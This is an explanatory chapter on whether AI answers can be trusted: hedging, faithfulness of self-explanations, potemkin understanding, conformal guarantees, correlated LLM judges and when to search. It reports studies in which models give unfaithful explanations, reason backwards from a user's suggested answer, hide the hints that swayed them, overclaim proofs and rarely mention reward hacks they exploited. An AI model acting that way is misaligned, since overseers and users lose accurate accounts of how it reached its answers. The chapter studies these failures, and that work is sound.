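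Yona and colleagues reply that they want faithful uncertainty for factual claims, not for fiction or other creative work. Even in a long factual answer, the model can flag one date or one line of code and leave the rest plain. They offer no data on how users respond to this. Liu and colleagues come closer to providing some. In their study, human judges preferred replies written under the MetaFaith instructions in 83% of comparisons, but the competing replies came from the same models with a simpler instruction to express uncertainty. The judges were choosing between two ways of hedging, so the result is little evidence of whether they would have preferred a decisive answer.

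Suppose the two-level system, which gets 80 of 100 questions right, attaches a hedge to each of its 40 doubtful answers and states the other 60 plainly. A user who checks every hedged answer, and finds the truth each time, is left with 1.2 errors on average. If the system instead attached the same general warning to all 100 answers, she would have to check 94 of them to do as well. Reading 40 hedges therefore saves her 54 checks, which seems worthwhile if she intended to check at all. A user who never checks would only find the hedges irritating.

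Real models separate their answers less sharply than this, so the saving would be smaller. It might vanish if their hedges were as loosely tied to confidence as those that Yona and colleagues measured in 2024. Users who dislike hedging may have come to dislike it because of such hedges. If so, their dislike is reasonable, but it is a poor guide to how they would respond to hedges that matched the model's confidence more closely.

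A reader who knows why a model is unsure can also decide better what to do next. If a question about Springfield could refer to several towns, the model can ask which one she means. If it has not learned when the town hall opened, it can send her to the local archive. A confidence figure of 0.6 could stand for either case. Yona and colleagues therefore want models to trace the source of their uncertainty before putting it into words, and they list this among the field's unsolved problems.

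## Whether right answers and good explanations can come apart

Users ask models to explain their confident answers as well as their doubtful ones. A good explanation lets listeners see for themselves why an answer is right, which a record of accuracy or a confidence figure cannot do. But a source may be unable to explain a right answer, or may explain a wrong one well.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates imagines two guides to Larissa, a town in northern Greece. One knows the road from having travelled it, while the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about the way. Socrates points out that the second guide will lead people there just as well. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless their owner tied them up. True opinions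 do good while they stay, but people lose them unless they tie them down by working out why they are true.

A traveller who reaches Larissa has lost nothing by following the ignorant guide. But if a stranger on the road insists that the town lies the other way, the guide who knows the road can explain why the stranger is mistaken, while the ignorant guide cannot and may turn back.

People expect at least three things from an explanation. It should support the answer, so that anyone who accepts the explanation has good reason to accept the answer. It should be faithful, meaning it reports what actually produced the answer. And the listener should be able to follow it.

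Anna was right that 1,001 is not prime, but her explanation could fail on any of these points. If she says that it isn't prime because its digits add up to 2, her reason is true but does not support her answer. If she says that she divided by 7, when she remembered the answer from a quiz, her reason supports the answer but is not faithful. She might also say that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 562 when divided by 1,001, and that the remainder would be 1 if 1,001 were prime. This is conclusive and may be how she found the answer, but a listener who doesn't know Fermat's little theorem can't follow it.

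How much each failure matters depends on what the listener wants. If she only wants to check this answer, she needs an explanation that she can follow and that supports it, even if Anna reached the answer another way. But to judge whether Anna will be right next time, she needs to know how Anna actually reached it.

### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a right answer with an unfaithful explanation. Researchers at the company traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once, without writing out any steps. Two calculations run side by side, and the model then combines them:

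1. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other finds the last digit. Features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5, as if the model had memorised the addition table for single digits.
3. The only number ending in 5 that lies within 5 of 92 is 95, and the model gives that answer.

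When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two calculations as before. They also checked that the last-digit features affect the output. The model correctly predicted 1995 in an academic citation where the year came from adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, it predicted 1998.

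Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, and separately learned to add by developing whatever internal method gave the right result.

The explanation supports the answer and is easy to follow, so it serves a user who only wants to check the sum. It could mislead someone who wants to know how the model makes errors. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is ten too low, but a model with a poor estimate of the size might as easily give 105, which is ten too high.

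Unfaithful reasoning did more harm in another of Anthropic's examples. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate such a cosine unaided. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the tracing showed that it got this figure by dividing the user's answer by 5. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76.) A user would think the model had confirmed his answer independently. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model did carry out the calculation it described.

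### What a chain of thought leaves out

Tracing even a short prompt takes a researcher several hours, so most studies of faithfulness use a faster test. Researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell. In their written reasoning, they justified A on other grounds and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell most, by 36 percentage points, in another version where the user suggested an answer. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested models trained to reason at length.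 When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%. It also depended on the hint:

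| Hint | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers judge an acknowledgement. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A more lenient procedure, which began by searching for key words, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The results can differ because a model's reasoning can mention the professor but present the answer as independently reached. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's main measure,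 almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was more lenient. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some models may have switched answers by chance and had no influence from the hint to report.

A model that followed a correct hint without mentioning it would give a right answer with a false explanation, and a reader could not tell. Readers often see less than researchers do, because many products show only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search to look for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither.

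Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out and still be faithful in what it includes. They took reasoning in which small models hadn't mentioned a hint and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had affected those answers. They also had the models attempt each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With less conspicuous hints, more attempts made little difference to that chance.

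The objection describes the models fairly, but it offers a reader only limited reassurance. She usually sees one attempt, and it may leave out whatever decided the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. The reader then sees steps that the model did use, but not the hint that influenced them.

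### Whether a model's account of itself carries any information

To explain an answer, a model runs again and produces more text. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model with no access to how it produced the answer cannot report how it did so, and its explanation is just another output with no special authority. He calls such outputs "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they are supposed to explain. He still thinks they can be useful as arguments for a user to weigh. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula has much more need to know what the formula does than how the model came up with it.

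The weak point in the argument is the premise that a model has no access to how it reached its answer. A model that explains an answer reads the same question again and repeats much of its earlier computation, so some information about how it reached the answer may be available. Only experiments can show whether the model uses that information, and the experiments on privileged access described earlier gave mixed results.

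Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. A model judges, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its judgement. The researchers then choose a similar patient from the same data, differing in at most two features. Another model predicts the first model's judgement of this patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. They measure the benefit as

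gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, so the gain is 33% (0.10/0.30).

All 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave explanations that helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answers helped less, even when those other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider lacks.

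An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without being faithful. Someone who wrongly believed that Claude carries the one when adding would still predict nearly all its sums correctly. And for 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observer models made the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

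A more convincing explanation can be a less faithful one. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input so that they would decide differently. Larger models did this better. When the prompt guided models with rationales, their edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people would point to, but less likely to change the models' own decisions.

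### Good definitions, poor use

People also treat a good explanation of a concept as evidence that the person who gave it can use the concept. Teachers rely on this when they ask for a definition in an exam. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the inference works for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. If a model can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, it might define a haiku perfectly and still be unable to write one. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that had nothing behind their facades.

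They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave them three tasks using the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of responses that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
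| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers scaled the first published rate so that guessing between yes and no scores 1, which makes the rate double the share of wrong responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed least often at producing examples (23% of the time), and Qwen2-VL failed most often (62%).

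One objection is that people also recite definitions they cannot apply, and the researchers did not give people the same tasks. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. They also ran a simulation in which they credited a model with understanding only if it gave the definition and classified several examples correctly. This extra requirement only modestly improved the odds that the model would then get ten further questions right. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would meet it only 35% of the time.

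Some of the answers about psychological biases may also be open to dispute, because experts had to judge whether Reddit posts showed a bias such as the sunk cost fallacy.

The researchers then asked models whether their own examples fit the concept. This avoids disputes about labels, because a model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In a related test, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked the answer wrong.

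A consistent model could still use concepts incorrectly, though. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself but failed 39% of the time when producing examples and 52% when editing them. All these models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the reason for testing use separately from definition does not depend on the exact rates.

### Coherent and wrong

Newer models can also write a sound-looking argument for a wrong answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models sixty graduate-level problems in microeconomics, each with one verified answer. Every problem came in two versions, one of which contained an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, another language model marked the results as follows:

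| | Plain version | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62% | 49% |
| Reasoning matches the reference solution | 58% | 46% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning shown | 86% | 85% |

On the plain problems, 86 of every 100 responses were coherent but only 62 were right, so at least 23 must have been coherent and wrong. With the irrelevant passage, 51 were wrong, and at least 35 of those were coherent. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the steps would have accepted most of the wrong answers. In a few responses, the answer was right but the judge rejected the reasoning, although a judge working from one reference solution may sometimes reject a valid alternative.

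Asking the models to explain their steps raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but it did not reduce the drop in accuracy caused by the irrelevant passage. Training in reasoning did not clearly reduce that drop either. Models that reason by default lost 11 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment comes close to testing Socrates' claim about what keeps a true opinion in place. The irrelevant passage corresponds to the stranger on the road to Larissa, and adding it turned many of the model's right answers into wrong ones, whether or not the model had to explain itself. Irrelevant details also distract people, and Akimitsu did not test any people, so the result does not show that models are more easily led away from right answers than economics students are.

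### Proof without understanding

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison because some competitions grade only the final answer and others grade the whole argument. In early 2025, leading models did well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025) then tested such models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs, with experts grading the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5%.

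That gap closed quickly. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. The earlier failure therefore showed the limits at the time of models trained mainly to produce final answers, rather than a lasting inability to construct arguments.

People can now also know that a proof is correct without understanding it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms. AI systems can write such proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced Lean proofs for three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

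A formal proof gives an answer the strongest possible support, even if it does not reflect how the model found the result. But it may not help a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true, which idea makes the proof work, or what else that idea would prove. She also has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement is no use to her. Mathematicians have faced a milder version of this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check far more cases than a person could and proved that four colours are enough for any map. Few people doubt the theorem today, but many still find the proof unsatisfying because it does not help them see why four is enough.

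### Whether better systems will explain better

Training that rewards only right answers does not directly encourage faithful explanations. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found such training made models acknowledge hints somewhat more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit a flaw in the scoring, they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. Rewarding explanations that people like could make matters worse. If a model added two numbers by making two parallel estimates, for example, people would probably prefer an explanation about carrying the one to an honest description of what the model did.

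Greater size does not reliably improve a model's explanations either. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. Two models of the same size, 32 billion parameters, acknowledged them in 56% and 81% of cases. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among smaller open models, but found no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

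Success in new situations, where memorised answers and shortcuts tend to fail, is evidence that an AI system's method reflects how the subject actually works. Such a method is worth explaining, but the system may not be able to explain it accurately. Claude's method of addition is an example. The features that add 6 and 9 also help the model predict dates in citations and the end times of astronomical observations, so the method transfers well, but Claude describes it wrongly.

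A model's explanation is more closely linked to its answer when the problem is hard. A model cannot solve a long problem in a single step, so it has to write down intermediate results and use them. At least part of its chain of thought must then be work it used to reach the answer, which is why the chain can be informative even when it leaves things out. The link weakens if a model becomes able to do more of the work internally, such as a sum it no longer needs to write out.

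In some tasks, such as writing a proof or a legal opinion, the answer is itself an argument, so developers can reward the quality of the argument directly. Rapid progress on olympiad proofs suggests that models learn to argue well when someone grades their arguments.

These considerations suggest that as models improve, their explanations will support their answers better, at least in subjects where someone can check the argument. They give much less reason to expect faithful explanations, because a grader who reads only the argument can't see how the model produced it. Explanations may also become harder to follow if models solve problems with methods that few people understand.

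### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Doctors have long used treatments they cannot explain. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood. He adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so demanding explanations may favour a plausible story over a treatment that works. He thinks regulators should ask for evidence that an AI system is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and limit its use to that task.

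Testing a program's accuracy may not reveal that it has learned a dangerous pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project in which researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where most of them did well. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they chose a less accurate method that they could inspect.

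More test data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those patients would also have had intensive care. London could answer that the program was tested on the wrong task, since predicting deaths under existing care differs from deciding who should receive care. A trial of the program making those decisions would have shown the danger, but patients might have died in it, whereas reading one rule revealed the danger before anyone used the program.

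The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this kind of readability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She rejects the assumption that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful categories such as age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example is a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict a new arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences at any age. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial program that may use more than a hundred pieces of information.

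Rudin is as critical of explanations added afterwards as she is of black boxes. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it would amount to the same model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user doesn't know which. Durán and Jongsma make a similar complaint about using one program to explain another, but they conclude that doctors should rely on tested black boxes, while Rudin concludes that doctors should use readable models.

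Nobody can reduce a general-purpose language model to three rules, so Rudin's preferred solution is unavailable for most of the questions people ask a chatbot. That leaves London's approach of testing each use, and self-explanations of the kind Rudin distrusts. These explanations can still be of some use to a doctor if she treats them as arguments to check. If a model cites asthma as its reason for sending a pneumonia patient home, anyone who knows medicine can see the mistake. But if the explanation leaves out asthma, the doctor can't conclude that asthma played no part.

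### Explaining and knowing one's limits

An explanation gives the listener another way to find errors, but it does not show that the source can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Clara explained her wrong answer clearly without realising it was wrong. Boris recognised that he did not know the answer and explained nothing. Petrov and colleagues found Clara's problem in models that attempted olympiad proofs in early 2025. The models consistently claimed to have solved problems on which they earned few marks or none.

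Akimitsu measured the two abilities on the same problems. In a separate conversation, he asked each model to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings correlated only weakly with success (−0.19). The models got about 67% of the plain problems right in each of the two groups they rated easiest, 59% in the next group and 38% in the group they rated hardest. They could recognise the hardest problems to some extent, but their ratings did little to predict success on the rest. Working through the problems first might have improved the ratings, although that does not always help.

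The irrelevant passages reduced accuracy most on the problems that models had rated easiest, by 18 percentage points, compared with 6 on those rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the models never solved many of the hardest problems even without the passage, so their accuracy on these could not fall. The models also rated problems as slightly easier with the passage than without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

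Suppose a reviewer has time to check only the 17% of problems that the models rated hardest. On the versions with an irrelevant passage, she would find about 22% of the wrong answers, hardly more than if she had picked the same number of problems at random. Most of the wrong answers she missed would have a complete explanation whose conclusion followed from its steps.

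## What can take the place of the model's own report

A reviewer who gets so little help from a model's difficulty ratings needs another way to find its mistakes. People who use measuring instruments solved a similar problem long ago by relying on the maker's knowledge of an instrument's limits, since the instrument itself can't report them.

### The thermometer and its maker

Mercury freezes at about −39 °C. On a colder night, the column in a mercury thermometer stops falling, and the reading looks just like an accurate one. The maker knows this and prints the lowest usable temperature on the case, so someone who expects −50 °C can buy an alcohol thermometer instead.

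The thermometer cannot indicate when its readings are unreliable, but the maker and the user together can work that out. This works because the maker can state the limit in one line, and the user can tell from the weather forecast whether the temperature is about to pass it. The maker can also test the thermometer across its whole range, and next year's readings will depend on the same physics as today's.

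A program that only reads handwritten postcodes comes close to having a clearly stated range within which it is reliable. A general-purpose chatbot has no such stated range, and its developer may replace the model before anyone has established where it is reliable.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has answered n test questions without an error. If its true error rate were e, the probability of such a run would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

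e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. With 100 error-free trials, the bound is about 3%. To show that a system makes fewer than 1 error in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 error-free trials. If one error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and she needs about 47,000 trials in total.

At five minutes per answer, marking 30,000 answers takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. The trials must also be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of 1,000 questions make 30,000 trials, but a model that can answer one wording can usually answer the others, so they may give little more information than 1,000 independent trials.

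A record also applies only to the mix of questions that produced it. Suppose that 300 of the 30,000 clean trials concerned drug interactions. For those questions, the bound on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%. If half of a hospital's questions concern drug interactions, the record is compatible with an overall error rate of about 0.5%, fifty times the advertised limit of 0.01%. If the hospital asks about something the test never included, the record sets no limit.

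Thermometer makers can predict how a thermometer will perform at temperatures they haven't tested because they understand how mercury responds to heat. For this reason, computational reliabilism counts accepted theory, as well as past success, as evidence of reliability. But nobody has a theory that the hospital could use to work out which drug interactions a language model has learned.

### A guarantee from held-out cases

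Conformal prediction is a method that turns test results into a guarantee about the next case. Suppose a model answers questions with four options and gives each option a probability. A developer who wants the system to miss the right option at most 10% of the time can proceed as follows:

1. She sets aside 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training.
2. She gives each question a score that is high when the right answer looked unlikely to the model, such as 1 minus the probability of the right option.
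3. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n questions and an error target α, she takes the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, the system scores every option in the same way and returns all those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, every option with a probability of at least 0.2 passes. A question on which the model's probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 gets one answer. A question with 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05 gets three, which warns the user that the model is uncertain even though its output expresses no doubt.

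The guarantee follows from counting. If the new question is like the 99 old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places, in which case the right option passes.

Statisticians call the assumption exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. It fails when users start asking about new subjects. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting such guarantees without this assumption.

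Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all questions, so protection can be much weaker for unusual ones. The figure is also an average over the possible choices of the 99 questions. With one particular set, the long-run share could easily be 87% or 93%.

The guarantee holds even if the score is useless. If the developer replaced the scores with random numbers, each option would pass about 90% of the time, and the user would get an average of 3.6 options out of four. To give short lists, the system needs a score that separates right options from wrong ones, and that score still has to come from the model, even though the developer sets the threshold.

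An open-ended question has too many possible answers for a system to score them all. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore apply the threshold to the decision to answer. They compute an uncertainty score for the model's answer to each held-out question, and the system answers a new question only if its score is at or below the threshold. The counting argument then guarantees how often the system will answer, for instance at least half the time. It does not guarantee that the answers are right, so they derive a second bound:

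share of given answers that are right ≥ k × accuracy / (a + 1/(n + 1))

Here a is the target share of questions to answer, k is a lower bound on the share of right answers that the threshold keeps, and accuracy is the share of the n held-out questions that the model got right. Suppose a model got 60% of 999 held-out questions right, and the system should answer half of all questions. If the threshold keeps at least 70% of the right answers, the bound is 0.7 × 0.6/0.501, so about 84% of the answers the system gives should be right.

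This second bound is less secure than the first because the proof treats accuracy on the held-out questions as the model's true accuracy, when it is only an estimate. In the example, that estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues also propose an uncertainty score that measures how strongly the layers thought to store facts alter the model's internal activity, and how closely this activity resembles the activity behind earlier correct answers. They tested it on six sets of questions with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On average, 75.0% of the answers the models gave were correct, more than with any competing score. For Gemma 3 4B, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based only on word probabilities.

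A quarter of the answers given were still wrong. The new score also had to be trained on labelled questions from the same six sets, so the results don't show how well it would work on an unfamiliar subject.

### Checking the answer itself

For some tasks, people can check the answer directly, so its source hardly matters. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, whether the factors came from an expert or a lucky guess.

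A proof checker such as Lean can check a proof of any claim that someone can state in its formal language, including much of mathematics and some properties of computer programs. An overconfident model does little harm here, because Lean rejects its bad proofs. But the formal statement may not match the claim someone meant to prove. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but her formal version mistakenly covers only even numbers greater than 2 that are prime. No such numbers exist, so the statement has no counterexamples and counts as true. A model can prove it in a few lines and Lean will accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture will remain unproved.

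Software tests can check a program if someone can specify the correct output for at least some inputs, but they miss errors on inputs that nobody tried. Suppose a program uses Clara's rule and calls any number above 5 prime unless 2, 3 or 5 divides it. It is right about every number from 6 to 48 but wrong about 49, which is 7 × 7. A tester who checks every number from 6 to 48 sees 43 correct answers and misses the error. The 3/n bound does not apply to these results because it requires inputs drawn at random from those that users will enter. If a model writes both the program and the tests, the tests may contain the same mistake.

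Retrieval covers questions whose answers someone has written down. Software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's input. This supplies facts the model lacks, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that it brings new uncertainty when the documents are irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory. The usual confidence measures may not detect that a document conflicts with the model's answer.

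Retrieval can also make a model less likely to decline unanswerable questions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and others were ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

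Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, so the harm was usually slight. Models declined to answer more often when the search results indicated that a question had no answer, but people seldom write such pages, and a search engine nearly always returns something.

A second model can comment on any answer, including essays and advice that no formal test covers. Its weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with models that judged which of two responses was better. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

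n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. In a group of ten judges built from five open models, ρ was 0.206, so the ten were worth about 3.5.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and agreed with the reference labels about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three independent judges with 92% accuracy. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since three good judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

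Choosing a model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Even different types of program can make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the decision model mentioned earlier. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though disagreement is still a good reason to check an answer.

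### Why tools may increase the need for self-knowledge

Yona and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that tools make a model's self-knowledge more important. A search engine solves what they call the storage problem, because the model no longer has to contain every fact. But it creates the control problem of deciding when to search, when to stop, and whether to believe a page that contradicts what the model has stored. The software around the model could make these decisions based on the type of question, but Yona and colleagues describe such software as "flying blind". They add that a low error rate in a test with tools may reflect good search results, and that the model's weakness will emerge only when the search fails.

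The two-level system from the earlier example shows how much a signal from the model could help. Without tools, it is right 98% of the time on 60 of every 100 questions and 53% of the time on the other 40. Suppose a search finds the right answer 90% of the time on both kinds. If the system always searches and uses the result, it gets 90 answers right. If it answers the 60 questions without searching and searches only for the other 40, it gets 58.8 + 36 = 94.8 right, with 40 searches instead of 100. The flat system can't choose which questions to search for in this way because its confidence is the same on all of them.

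But any other component that could tell the 60 from the 40 could sort the questions just as well in the model's place.

### Needless and missed searches

Current models are not very good at judging when they need to search. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined two search agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model. One could have answered correctly without searching in 20.2% of its search steps, and the other in 27.7%. In the steps where they didn't search, 63% and 34% of the information they produced was wrong. These error rates probably overstate how many searches the agents missed, because some of the errors may have been reasoning mistakes that searching would not have fixed.

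Extra searches can also lower accuracy. *AutoSearch* (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B search a fixed number of times. On simple factual questions, accuracy was close to its best after one search. On questions that combine several facts, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' own decisions about whether to search with simple fixed rules. In one task, seven models had to describe 500 people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for five of the models, with the share of requests on which they searched in brackets.

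| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

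None of the seven models scored higher when it decided for itself whether to search than when it always searched. On this task, a developer could have ignored the models' self-assessment without lowering their scores, though this would have required more searches.

The last column suggests that better decisions about when to search could raise scores further. Searching lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on 32% of the requests it already handled well without searching. But the hindsight scores are too optimistic as a target, because they come from picking the better of two results after seeing both, and so include lucky variation between runs.

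### Leaving the decision to something else

A separate program can decide when to search without consulting the model. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained programs to do this from the question alone, using features such as its type or how many people view the Wikipedia pages of the things it mentions. They tested these programs with Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of 500 questions.

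On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, always searching lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%. A router that used only the type of question reached 64.0% and searched for 29% of the questions. A method based on the model's word probabilities reached 65.0% and searched for 22%, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Perfect decisions about when to search would have given 73.6%, well above both. On most of the other sets, the routers searched for nearly every question, so their good results there mainly show that always searching is hard to improve on.

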